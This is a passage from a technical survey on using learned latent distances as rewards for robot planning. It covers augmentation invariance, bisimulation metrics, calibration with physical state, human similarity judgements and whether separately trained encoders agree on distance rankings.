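In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how data augmentation affects the latents of robot policies that imitate demonstrations. They replayed recorded demonstrations in a simulator with new textures, lighting or object colours. They divided the average latent distance between two appearances of the same state by the average distance between two states with the same appearance. Without augmentation, changing the textures and lighting moved the latent about a fifth as far as changing the state (a ratio of 0.216). Training on varied textures and lighting cut this ratio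 to about 0.04, but the ratio for the target object's colour stayed at about 0.16. It fell to 0.048 only when training varied that colour too. So the encoders learned to ignore fairly precisely what the designers had varied. The measurement covers only one training run per task and four states in each, and the ratio can also fall because the latents of different states move further apart.

The effect of ignoring appearance varied by task. Varying textures and lighting raised the success rate by an average of 10.0 percentage points across seven tasks, but the estimated effects ranged from a loss of 11.4 points for putting a bowl in a drawer to a gain of 48.3 points for putting two groceries in a basket.

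Each robot had two cameras, and it made little difference whether both showed the same altered textures or colours. But when the researchers drew the target 10 cm from its true position in both views, success was 3.3 points lower if they moved it in different directions than if they moved it in the same direction.

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) report a close counterpart to the two-block example in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*. They trained a robot to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape on a spoken-style text command. Without augmentation, it succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials. With random hue shifts over the whole colour wheel, along with changes in saturation and brightness, it succeeded in 48.8%. It picked the right ball in 39 trials and the wrong colour in about 37, so it was practically guessing. When they kept the other changes but left hue alone, success rose to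 95.0%, and the robot never picked the wrong ball.

This experiment shows how augmentation can make a policy ignore colour, but the image encoder was frozen, so it doesn't show any effect on latent distances. The gentler recipe may also fail as a remedy for an encoder trained to ignore the augmentations, because it still varied saturation down to zero, which turns an image grey. A policy that imitates demonstrations can cope with some grey images and use colour in the rest, but an encoder that has to give every image the same latent as its grey copy has to discard colour.

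### Closeness in time

Training can also pair two frames a few steps apart in the same recording, so that the passage of time replaces the augmentation. Taken literally, the content and style theorem would then classify everything that moves during a recording as style. The latent would lose the arm and the puck but keep the colour of the tablecloth, which is constant within a recording but differs between recordings. These pairs also form chains. If each frame shares a latent with the next, the first and last frames of a successful push also share one, and the reward stays constant throughout the push.

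If all the recordings come from the same table, no such constant distinguishes them. The encoder then has to use something that changes and, as in the Gaussian theory, it favours slow variables. The gap between the frames determines what counts as slow. A gripper that takes 20 frames to cross the table barely moves in one frame, but after 50 frames it could be anywhere, while a puck that mostly lies still is usually in the same place.

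Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, therefore use two kinds of pairs. Frames close in time train the whole latent, and all hidden variables may change between them. Matched pairs, such as one moment seen from two cameras, train only one block of coordinates to agree. Hua, Liu and colleagues prove that, under Gaussian assumptions like those of Klindt and colleagues, training recovers that block and the remaining coordinates, each up to its own rotation. A designer can then leave out camera position and lighting by measuring distance only in the block trained to agree.

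The matched pairs must vary everything that the first block should ignore. If the lights always dim in proportion to how far the camera moves, some combination of brightness and camera position never changes within a pair, and the encoder can't distinguish that combination from content.

In a simulated cube-pushing task with a moved camera, policies that used only the first block brought the cube within 10 cm of the goal in 71.5% of attempts, compared with 25.0% for policies that used LeJEPA's latents. The LeJEPA policies also did worse with the usual camera (67.3% against 99.3%), so the moved camera doesn't explain the whole gap. In a cleaner test, removing the matched-pair loss from SplitJEPA lowered success with a moved camera, while success under the usual conditions remained high.

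### Can a designer foresee the effect?

Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that people usually design augmentations from their knowledge of the domain. For robots that handle crops, *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that the designers of its method still choose by hand which parts of the image are relevant and how to change them.

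Benchmark scores also influence the choice of augmentations. Xiao and colleagues justify leaving random rotation and texture changes out of leading contrastive methods by showing that these augmentations hurt results on some benchmarks. But a benchmark reveals that an augmentation has removed information only if one of its tasks needs that information. Watanabe and colleagues widened the default colour changes of a robot-learning library as far as they could while keeping the images readable. On one set of simulated tasks, success was 89.8% with these changes and 89.4% without, because the tasks rarely require a robot to tell objects of the same shape apart by colour. When the test images were converted to grey, the policy trained without the changes fell to 10.0%, while the one trained with them stayed at 90.5%.

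Even people who know the domain well can be surprised by an augmentation's effects. Rotating a picture changes the position of the objects in it as well as their orientation. When von Kügelgen and colleagues re-rendered scenes so that only the hues differed, the encoder still lost one of the object's three position coordinates ($R^2$ of 0.15), and they had no explanation for this. An earlier layer of the same network still encoded that coordinate ($R^2$ of 0.88).

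A designer can look for such losses before using the distance as a reward. Jiang and colleagues' ratio, which needs only images that differ in a single factor, would show whether moving or recolouring the puck still changes the latent. TLDA automatically selects which pixels to alter, sparing those that most affect the policy's decisions. This selection depends on the current policy, which may not yet have learned that the colour of a block matters.

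## The case for tying distance to the task

Suppose two people have the same recordings of a robot arm pushing a puck, and the same goal image. One cares only about getting the puck onto its target, and the other only about getting the arm into its parking position. One plan puts the puck on target but leaves the arm 10 cm off, and another parks the arm but leaves the puck 10 cm off. Any method that computes latent distance from the recordings alone gives both people the same distance, so it ranks the two plans wrongly for at least one person. More recordings or a better regularizer won't help, because the recordings are equally compatible with both tasks. On this view, information about what matters for the task has to come from outside the recordings, through rewards, labels or a person's judgement.

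Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) give a practical reason to tie distance to the task in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. Most of what a self-driving car's cameras record, such as clouds and the details of buildings, is irrelevant to driving, but an encoder trained to reconstruct the images has to keep it.

Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*, try to separate relevant from irrelevant information without rewards. Any sequence of actions, even a random one, is a correct way to reach the state it ends in. They therefore train the latent space so that planning toward the final image of a recording recovers the actions that led to it. This favours what the robot can control over lighting and other changes that its actions don't cause. They report that the learned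 distance worked as a reward for reaching, pushing and rope handling. But the robot controls both the arm and the puck, so the two people still disagree. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) also aims to keep everything an agent can control. It argues that tying the latents to one known reward is less suitable when the task is unknown or may change.

### Similar rewards, similar futures

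A bisimulation metric takes its information from rewards. Two states are close if they give similar rewards now and lead to states that are themselves close. In the form that Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) give in *MICo*, the distance satisfies

$$d(x,y)=\max_a\Big[\,|r_x^a-r_y^a|+\gamma\,W_d(P_x^a,P_y^a)\Big],$$

where $r_x^a$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $x$, $P_x^a$ the distribution of the next state, and $\gamma$ the discount. The Wasserstein distance $W_d$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$ itself, over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The definition is circular but not empty. Starting from $d=0$ everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly leads to a single solution, because each round shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor $\gamma$.

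Castro and colleagues use an example with two states and one action. In state $x$ the agent earns a reward of 1, then stays in $x$ or drops to $y$ with equal probability. In $y$ it stays forever and earns nothing. Turning the future of $x$ into that of $y$ means moving half the probability from $x$ to $y$, so with $\gamma=0.9$

$$d(x,y)=1+0.9\times\tfrac12\,d(x,y),$$

which gives $d(x,y)=1/0.55\approx1.82$. The repeated calculation starts at 0 and passes through 1, 1.45 and 1.65 on its way there. The expected discounted reward is also 1.82 from $x$, and 0 from $y$. In general, the difference between the best achievable values of two states is never larger than their bisimulation distance.

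Like the step count, this distance doesn't depend on pixels or latent coordinates. If a lamp never affects the reward, the distance between two states that differ only in the lamp is zero.

Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step on which the puck is on its target, and follows a fixed policy that moves the puck there and keeps it there. A state $k$ steps from success then differs in reward from a successful state for $k$ steps, so the distance between them is $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. This is the discounted step count from Destrade and colleagues' task, but the reward determines where the count ends. Once the puck is on its target, the distance to the goal state is zero, even if the arm is 15 steps from its pose in the goal image.

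Fixing the policy also discards information. A puck three pushes to the left of the target and one three pushes to the right lead to the same sequence of rewards, so the distance between them is zero. This does no harm for that target, but an encoder that merges the two states is useless for a goal on the left. The full definition distinguishes the two states by taking the maximum over actions, because pushing right helps in only one of them.

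### Deep versions

Zhang and colleagues' method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, trains an encoder whose L1 distances match a bisimulation metric for the current policy. For two randomly paired moments $i$ and $j$ it minimizes

$$\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2(\hat P_i,\hat P_j)\Big)^2,$$

where $z$ is a latent, $r$ a reward and $\hat P$ a learned Gaussian prediction of the next latent. Gaussians allow a simple formula for $W_2$, a variant of the Wasserstein distance. The loss sets a target for every distance, so stretching the latent space generally raises it. However, if the recordings contain no differences in reward, a collapsed encoder has a loss of zero. A sparse reward that the agent never earns is therefore no better than no reward.

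The bisimulation encoder compared best with other methods when the images contained distractions. On simulated robots against plain backgrounds, an agent that reconstructs images generally learned best, but with natural videos in the background, the bisimulation encoder did much better. In a driving simulator, the agent using it drove 179 m on average, compared with 123 m for an agent that learned directly from pixels and 107 m for DeepMDP, a related latent model, though it crashed harder than DeepMDP.

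Computing the metric exactly takes time that grows with about the fifth power of the number of states. Castro and colleagues propose a distance, MICo, that pairs the next states independently instead of searching for the best pairing. This lowers the fifth power to the fourth and allows learning from sampled transitions, but it also means that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. In the two-state example, two agents that both start in $x$ may be in different states after one step, and MICo puts $x$ at a distance of 1.06 from itself. Subtracting half of each state's self-distance makes the distance from a state to itself zero, but lowers the distance between $x$ and $y$ from 1.82 to 1.29, which is less than their difference in value. The corrected distance therefore no longer guarantees that close states have similar values, although on average it exceeded the value difference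 in randomly generated problems.

Adding the MICo loss improved every standard agent that Castro and colleagues tried on 60 Atari games. On simulated robots, they replaced the loss in Deep Bisimulation for Control with MICo's, which raised the method's performance only to the level of a standard agent with an autoencoder. This fits Zhang and colleagues' own results for Deep Bisimulation for Control on plain backgrounds.

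These experiments used the latents as inputs to a policy or value function trained on a known reward, so they don't test latent distance as a reward. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) comes closer by adding a bisimulation encoder to a JEPA world model and planning in the resulting space.

### Distances between tasks

A single reward ties the encoder to a single task. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compare pairs of a state and a goal instead, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Closing a red drawer and closing a blue one should then be close together, because the rewards and futures are alike. One encoder, $\phi(s,g)$, represents the pair, and training fits a second encoder for single states, $\psi$, to the rule

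$$\psi(g)-\psi(s)=\phi(s,g)-\phi(g,g).$$

If the rule held exactly, the L1 distance between the latents of a state and a goal would equal the bisimulation distance between "get from $s$ to $g$" and "already at $g$", so a reward based on latent distance would have a definite meaning.

The rule can't hold exactly even on a straight track. Moving a puck from position 0 to either 3 or −3 takes three pushes, so the two tasks have the same $\phi$, and the rule gives positions 3 and −3 the same latent. But getting from −3 to 3 takes six pushes, so the rule also requires those latents to differ. In practice, $\psi$ can only approximately satisfy the rule. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation that the number of steps a task takes helps determine which tasks count as similar.

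The policies learned from 50,000 recorded steps in simulated workspaces. When the task was to position a drawer, policies using the encoder succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 46% for those using a VAE. With videos playing in the background, the rates were 45% for the encoder and 26% for the VAE. On a harder version with a button, the VAE did better without the videos (52% against 44%). The encoder also allowed a new way to specify goals. Instead of a goal image, the policy received a start and goal from a different workspace and had to do the equivalent in its own. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 28% for the best alternative.

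The reward in this definition is the same for every user because it depends only on whether the agent has reached the goal state. If the goal state includes the arm's pose, the task does too. The definition then doesn't help a user who cares only about the puck, and someone still has to define success more narrowly.

### Calibrating distances with the true state

A designer with a simulator or a tracking system can supply the relevant quantities directly. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, add a term to LeWorldModel's loss that compares latent distances with true ones. Their method, SCALE, draws 4,096 pairs of frames at each training step, half from within short clips and half from different recordings. If $q$ is a vector of chosen physical quantities, each standardized, the new term is

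$$1-\mathrm{corr}\big(\|z_i-z_j\|^2,\ \|q_i-q_j\|^2\big).$$

In Push-T, $q$ contains the agent's position and the block's position and angle. If the correlation is one, the physical distances determine the order of all latent distances. After standardizing, the weights still depend on the spread of the data, but the designer can now change them. Multiplying the arm's coordinates by 0.1 would make an error in the arm's pose count a tenth as much, which no augmentation can do.

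As a control, Hu and colleagues used the same labels to train a model called Aux, in which a small network learns to predict $q$ from the latent. This doesn't force $q$ to contribute much to latent distance. The table gives the rank correlation between latent and physical distances on unseen frames and planning success averaged over search budgets from 30 to 9,000 candidates.

| Task | Correlation: LeWorldModel | Aux | SCALE | Success: LeWorldModel | Aux | SCALE |
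|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

These results come from a refined version of the cross-entropy method. With the ordinary version, SCALE's gains ranged from 0.3 points on Reacher to 11.7 on Two-Room. The gains are small compared with the changes in correlation, and on Push-T the control did slightly better while barely changing the distances.

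The results also support using physical distance in general more strongly than they support limiting it to task-relevant quantities. When $q$ contained the full simulator state, including velocities and redundant coordinates, success changed by at most 1.2 points in seven of eight comparisons. A closer match to physical distance is not always better, either. In single training runs on PointMaze, success was 80.2% without the new term, 91.7% with a weight of 0.03, and 75.2% with a weight of 1. The drop may occur because straight-line distance ignores the walls, but success kept rising with the weight in Two-Room, which also has a wall.

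### Supervising the success criterion

*Supervise What Decides Success* proposes supervising the quantities that the success test measures. If a trial succeeds when the object is within 4 cm of its goal position and the hand within 2 cm, training should make both positions readable from the latent. A linear map predicts them from the outputs of both the encoder and the predictor, and the designer adds its error to the training loss. The designer removes the map before planning, and the planner still uses ordinary latent distance.

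With every quantity in the criterion supervised, success rose from 30.1% to 35.2% on stacking cubes, from 91.5% to 95.0% on Push-T, and from 68.5% to 71.9% on moving a cube. Success on a coffee-machine task didn't change significantly, though it rose 3.9 points when only the coffee pod's position was supervised. Most conditions had one training run, and the gains of five stacking models with different weights and seeds ranged from 1.35 to 11.35 points. The modest effect still seems real, because Aux, which uses nearly the same kind of loss, gained 2.2 points on Push-T and 4.0 on the cube with the same search budget and the ordinary cross-entropy method.

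Leaving part of the criterion out of the supervision could lower success. On stacking, supervising only the hand raised success by 5.9 points in trials where the object was already in place, but lowered it by 8.2 points in trials where the robot had to carry the object. Supervising only the object had the opposite effect. On the cube task, whose criterion ignores the hand, adding the hand's position made no significant difference.

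The loss doesn't directly control distance, which may have affected planning with a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder. Supervision cut the error in reading the hand's position from the predicted latent from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, but the success rate fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Reweighting the planning cost toward the directions that encode the hand did not restore the success rate.

The paper describes the success criterion, rather than the designer, as determining what to supervise. But someone had to write that criterion, and for stacking and coffee the researchers did. They required the hand to end within 2 cm of its goal position, a condition that someone who only wants the cubes stacked would drop.

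### Asking people what is similar

A person who can't write down the relevant quantities may still recognize when two outcomes are alike. Bobu and colleagues (*SIRL*, 2023) show people three robot movements, A, B and C, and ask which two are most similar. If a person picks A and B, training puts those two closer to each other than either is to C. Two movements that look different but agree in everything the person cares about end up close together. In simulation and a user study, the resulting representations generalized better than self-supervised ones, though Bobu and colleagues call them far from perfect.

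Such answers constrain only the order of distances, which is all a planner needs, but they depend on what the person has in mind. Someone thinking about spills may group movements by the tilt of a cup, while someone thinking about collisions may group them by the cup's height above the table. Bobu and colleagues also use the representation to learn a reward from further human input, rather than to measure distance to a goal image.

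### If the labels exist, why use latent distance?

The methods above seem to need the information that latent distance was supposed to replace. Anyone who can label every frame with the puck's position could train a network to predict that position from images, then plan with the distance in centimetres. A designer who already has a reward function could maximize it directly.

One argument for shaping a distance is that it may take fewer labels than learning a reward from scratch. Human comparisons are the most promising case, because a person can answer a few dozen questions but can't label a million frames. The argument is untested for the calibration methods. SCALE uses a state label for every training frame, and the Push-T recordings in *Supervise What Decides Success* contain 2.3 million frames. Neither method needs labels at planning time, but neither would a network that predicts positions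 from images. On a real robot, object positions would have to come from motion capture or an estimator.

Reuse across goals is a better reply to someone who already has a reward function. A reward for one target position can't be used for another, whereas a calibrated encoder accepts any goal image. How widely the encoder can be reused depends on what its training labels or rewards covered. Zhang and colleagues prove that a bisimulation encoder keeps the information needed for any new reward that depends only on factors the old one depended on. In their tests, an encoder trained on walking also worked for standing and running, but they expect it to fail at picking up objects because it would have learned to ignore them. The theorem covers only the information in the latent, and the distances still reflect the walking reward.

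Reuse is a weaker argument for latent distance when state labels are available, because a network that estimates the puck's position also works for every goal image. But latent distance is also sensitive to things nobody labelled, such as a second object that the plan shouldn't disturb. *Supervise What Decides Success* gives this as its reason for removing the linear map and planning with everything in the latent. Hu and colleagues trained a network to estimate position for Aux but removed it before planning, so their results don't show whether a calibrated latent distance works better than the physical distance it approximates.

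## Do separately trained encoders agree on distances?

Most encoders are trained without labels to calibrate their distances, and their training losses allow the latent space to be stretched or swirled. Two separately trained encoders could therefore assign different distances to the same pairs of inputs, though training may produce nearly the same geometry every time. Researchers have compared trained encoders by their distances, angles, nearest neighbours, and fit after a linear correction. These comparisons measure different things, and only some are relevant to a latent-distance reward.

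### Thirty models of the same images

In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models on each of two image datasets, using a different random seed for each model. They drew 100 pairs of test images and measured the Euclidean and geodesic distances between the images in each pair in all 30 models. The pairs stayed the same, so any change in a distance came from retraining.

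The smaller models had a two-dimensional latent space and were trained on three classes of handwritten digits from MNIST. Their decoders were injective by construction, as the identifiability theorem for geodesic distance requires. The larger models were ordinary VAEs with 64 latent dimensions, trained on photographs of faces from CelebA. Their decoders were not guaranteed to be injective, but the researchers checked that every small latent step changed the image.

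For each pair, Syrota and colleagues computed the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the distance across the models divided by its mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}.$$

If three models put two images at distances of 2, 3 and 4, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so the coefficient of variation is 0.33. If the distances are 2.9, 3 and 3.1, it is 0.033. Dividing by the mean makes geodesic distances, which are in pixel units, comparable with Euclidean distances, which are not.

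On both datasets, the coefficients for geodesic distance had a lower mean and a narrower spread than those for Euclidean distance. A one-sided t-test gave statistics of −8.64 for MNIST and −22.33 for CelebA, where a negative value means that geodesic distances varied less. The reported p-value is 1.00 in both cases because the stated null hypothesis is that geodesic distances vary less, and the data do not count against it. Under the usual null hypothesis, that geodesic distances vary at least as much as Euclidean ones, the same t-statistics give p-values below one in a billion.

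That figure somewhat overstates the certainty, because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and one unusual model affects every pair. A t-statistic also doesn't measure the size of a difference, so the larger value for CelebA may reflect more uniform coefficients rather than a bigger advantage for geodesic distance.

### Why a varying distance need not change the order

The coefficient of variation can be high even when the encoders agree on everything a planner needs. Suppose three encoders put one state at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the goal and another at 2, 4 and 6. Both coefficients are 0.5, but all three encoders put the second state twice as far from the goal as the first. The three latent spaces differ only in scale, so they rank the states in the same order.

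Rankings can change even when the coefficient is tiny. If one encoder gives two states distances of 10.0 and 10.1, and another gives them 10.1 and 10.0, each distance differs by about 1% between encoders, but the encoders rank the states in opposite orders.

Separately trained encoders are more likely to rank states in the same order if their distances vary together from one training run to the next. Suppose two states lie at average distances of 1.0 and 1.1 from the goal, and each distance has a coefficient of variation of 0.2 across runs. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the state that is farther on average will be nearer in about 37% of runs. If the variations come entirely from a common change of scale, the order never changes.

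Multiplying all of a model's latent coordinates by the same factor changes its Euclidean distances but not its geodesic distances, which don't depend on the coordinates. Some of the advantage of geodesic distance could therefore come from differences in scale that don't matter to a planner. The VAE's penalty discourages such differences, so they probably don't explain all of the advantage. Dividing each model's distances by their average before computing the coefficient would remove the effect of scale. Some of the advantage could also come from averaging, because each geodesic distance used an ensemble of eight decoders, and averaging over several networks can make a measurement more stable.

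On the gene-activity data that motivated the work, retrained models differed by more than scale. They produced similar clusters of cells, but the relationships between the clusters varied considerably. If encoders of robot images behaved the same way, they would reliably separate "puck on the left" from "puck on the right", but which of the two was nearer to "puck in the middle" could change from one training run to the next.

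### What each comparison can detect

Every way of comparing two latent spaces leaves out some differences between them. The table lists three changes of coordinates and whether each counts as disagreement in a comparison.

| What is compared | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Unequal stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances as they stand | no | yes | yes |
| Order of distances | no | no | often |
| Angles between latents | no | no | yes |
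| Identity of nearest neighbours | no | no | often |
| Latents after fitting a linear map | no | no | no |

The last row matters most for interpreting the literature, because a comparison that first fits a linear map can't detect an unequal stretch, and an unequal stretch made two exact world models rank goals in opposite orders.

### Agreement up to a linear map

*Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning* (Wang and Palmer, 2023) summarizes a theoretical result from Roeder and colleagues (2020) that, for some contrastive models, an invertible matrix relates the latents of two networks with the same architecture trained on the same contrastive loss. Wang and Palmer tested this on pairs of independently trained image networks, for which images with the same class label were positives. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations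 of two sets of latents that correlate best. The correlations rose as training continued and the latents of each class gathered around a common point. Because the analysis allows any linear combination, it doesn't test whether the networks agree on distances.

In this special case, however, we can calculate the distances. When training goes far enough, all images of a class end up at nearly the same latent, and if each class has equally many images, the class centres lie at equal angles to one another. For ten classes and latents of length one, any two centres are about 1.49 apart. Two encoders that reached this limit exactly would agree on every distance up to scale, because distances would be zero within a class and the same constant between classes. As a reward, such a distance would be as uninformative as the rule that puts any two different latents at distance 1.

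In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang and colleagues looked for linear agreement between JEPAs trained on different views of the same things. One pair of models was trained on images of toys taken from directions 160 degrees apart, and another on images from a car's front and rear cameras. The researchers fitted a linear map from one model's latents to the other's on some of the matched images and tested it on the rest. For the toys, the map explained 89% of the variance. The rank correlation between the two models' distances was 0.87, and on average 73% of an image's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models.

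Zhang and colleagues call the relation an approximate linear isometry, a map that preserves distances. But they computed the scores for distances and neighbours after using the fitted map to convert one model's latents to the other's coordinates. If the second encoder were an exact copy of the first, stretched by $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the rank correlation after this conversion would be 1. Without the conversion, displacements of $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$ in the first encoder's latent space would have lengths 3 and 4, while the corresponding displacements in the second's would have lengths 6 and 4, reversing which is longer.

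The ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the fitted map stretched a vector is more informative. For the toys, it was 1.68. Two encoders related by such a map would agree on which of two distances is larger if one is more than 1.68 times the other, but might disagree on closer comparisons. The original latents could differ more, because Zhang and colleagues first rescaled every latent coordinate to unit variance, which removes any stretch along the axes, and the map left 11% of the variance unexplained.

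A good linear fit is also easier to get than one might expect. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the images, which left nothing recognizable, the map still explained 62% of the variance, although the rank correlation of distances fell to 0.28. Their numbers also need some caution, because the share of variance explained on ImageNet photographs is 87% in one table and 49% in another, and two competing methods have identical scores on all four measures.

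### Agreement on angles

A stricter test compares encoders without fitting a map between them. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) describes each input by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Suppose the anchors have the latents $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and an image has the latent $(3,4)$. The image's relative representation is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Rotating or uniformly scaling the latent space leaves these numbers unchanged. Stretching it by $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ changes them to about $(0.83, 0.55)$, which makes the image more similar to the first anchor than to the second.

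Moschella and colleagues report that parts of separately trained networks can be joined through these cosine similarities without further training. This wouldn't work if independent training runs stretched the latent space in very different ways, so it is better evidence of shared geometry than a fitted linear map. But the agreement is about angles, and Euclidean distances also depend on the lengths of the latent vectors. A network that receives the similarities may also work despite errors that would change which of two nearly equal distances is larger. Syrota and colleagues treat this work as evidence that Euclidean latent distances are robust enough for practical use, but a result about cosines doesn't fully support that conclusion. They also report that geodesic distances are more robust than Euclidean ones.

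### Agreement on neighbours

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if one network processes images and another text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. To test it, researchers give a vision model a set of images and a language model the matching texts, then compare the two sets of latents.

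Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 combinations of a vision and a language model. They found two reasons why larger models look more alike than they are. For a fixed number of samples, the similarity that unrelated latents show by chance grows with the number of coordinates. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could produce a high score.

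Their correction shuffles the pairing of images and texts several hundred times and repeats the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. If $c$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, a score $s$ with a maximum of 1 becomes

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c},$$

or zero if $s$ is below $c$. If the raw score is 0.30 and shuffled pairs reach 0.25, for example, only 0.067 remains.

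Of the measures, Procrustes distance, the mismatch left after the best rotation, comes closest to testing agreement on distances. The correction reduced the correlation between its scores and the language model's performance from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues also found no significant agreement on the distances between nearby points. They conclude that capable models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

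*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison varies two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while the other measures are global and use them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. It counts the links that two models share in their minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the points with the least total length. This measure followed the same pattern as neighbour overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.968 between the two across the 204 combinations.

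The "local" and "global" measures are partly dependent, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. At most two points can share such a link, so with 1,024 points, at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links join a point to its nearest neighbour. Neither measure tests whether two models agree on which of two distant states is closer to a goal.

To bring distances back in, You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight between 0 and 1:

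$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_1-\log D_2|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the lengths of the link in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. This division removes differences in scale, which the coefficient of variation does not. A smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. If two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for $\tau=1$, 0.39 for $\tau=0.1$ and almost zero for $\tau=0.01$.

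With these three settings, neighbour overlap kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its unweighted score. You and colleagues emphasize the decline, and the fact that the advantage of more capable models fades along with it. But the figures also allow a rough estimate of the disagreement itself. If the differences in log length followed an exponential distribution with mean 0.16, the average weight would be $\tau/(\tau+0.16)$, which gives 86%, 38% and 6%. A difference of 0.16 in the logarithm is a factor of about 1.17. So where a vision model and a language model agree that two inputs are neighbours, they seem to put them at distances that differ by something like 17%. (This ignores the correction for chance and the possibility that different layers match best at different settings.)

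An error of 17% would rarely make a puck on its target look farther away than one across the table, but it could easily reverse the order of two near misses. Agreement within 17% may not even show that the models share a geometry. Distances between data points in high-dimensional spaces tend to bunch around a common value, so two unrelated models could also agree that closely.

You et al. repeated the analysis with a curved metric, which they estimated from how the latents vary around each point. Agreement was lower than with Euclidean distance, with 3.2% of the score left at $\tau=0.01$ compared with 5.8%. Switching to a curved metric therefore doesn't automatically make models agree. This result doesn't contradict Syrota et al., because the metric used here doesn't involve a decoder.

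Two copies of LeWorldModel trained with different seeds might agree on distances far better than these models, which differ in architecture, training data and kind of input. However, the models were compared on varied images and texts, while a planner compares images of one table on which a block has moved by a centimetre. Agreement about which encyclopedia pictures are alike may not carry over to such small differences.

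### Architecture, dimension and regularization

Two encoders trained for the same purpose can differ in more than their seed. *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (Wayland, Coupette and Rieck, 2024) measures how much latent spaces differ across combinations of method, settings and dataset. It uses persistent homology, which records the clusters and loops that appear as one connects points at larger and larger distances. This can reveal which settings the latent space is sensitive to, or that a training run went wrong. But persistent homology describes the shape of the whole cloud of latents and doesn't track which image sits where, so two encoders could produce clouds of the same shape and still place different states nearest the goal.

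Two accurate encoders can rank states differently if they have different numbers of latent dimensions. Suppose one state differs from the goal by 1 in the puck's position and by 2 in a lamp's brightness, while another differs by 2 in the puck's position alone. An encoder with too few dimensions to represent the lamp puts the states at distances of 1 and 2 from the goal. An encoder with enough dimensions to include the lamp puts them at about 2.24 and 2, so the second state is now nearer.

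The weight of a regularizer can change rankings too. In a β-VAE whose encoder and decoder are both linear, the latent means along each axis have a variance of

$$1-\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the training images along the direction that the axis encodes, and $\sigma^2$ is the fixed variance of the decoder's pixel noise. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 1, and $\lambda$ is 100 for the arm's position and 5 for a small puck's. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 4 lowers the variance from 0.99 to 0.96 for the arm and from 0.8 to 0.2 for the puck. This halves the latent distances that the puck's movements produce, while those for the arm hardly change. Once $\beta$ reaches 5, training stops using the puck's coordinate altogether.

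Studies that train only one model for each value of a training setting can't separate the setting's effect from the seed's. For example, the five stacking models in *Supervise What Decides Success* differed in both seed and supervision weight. The seed alone can make a large difference. Nicollier and colleagues trained ten Reacher encoders with a torus target and identical settings, and only half recovered the state well.

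### An experiment that would settle the question

None of the encoder comparisons above used the distances to control an agent. A direct test would train perhaps 30 encoders on the same robot recordings, changing only the seed, and first compare their rankings. For each goal image and each pair of other images, the experimenter would record which of the two each encoder places closer to the goal. You et al. cite an index of this kind by Soares et al. (2026), which compares relative distances in groups of three. The pairs should include near misses as well as random images, because small distortions matter for near misses.

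The second stage would plan by minimizing each encoder's distance to the goal. In Push-T, the real simulator could replace the learned predictor, so that the same actions lead to the same predicted outcomes and only their ranking depends on the encoder. The experiment should repeat planning several times for each encoder and goal, because the cross-entropy method is random. The choice of encoder matters only if results differ more between encoders than between repeated runs with the same one. Testing a reward like RIG's would likewise require training several policies per encoder.

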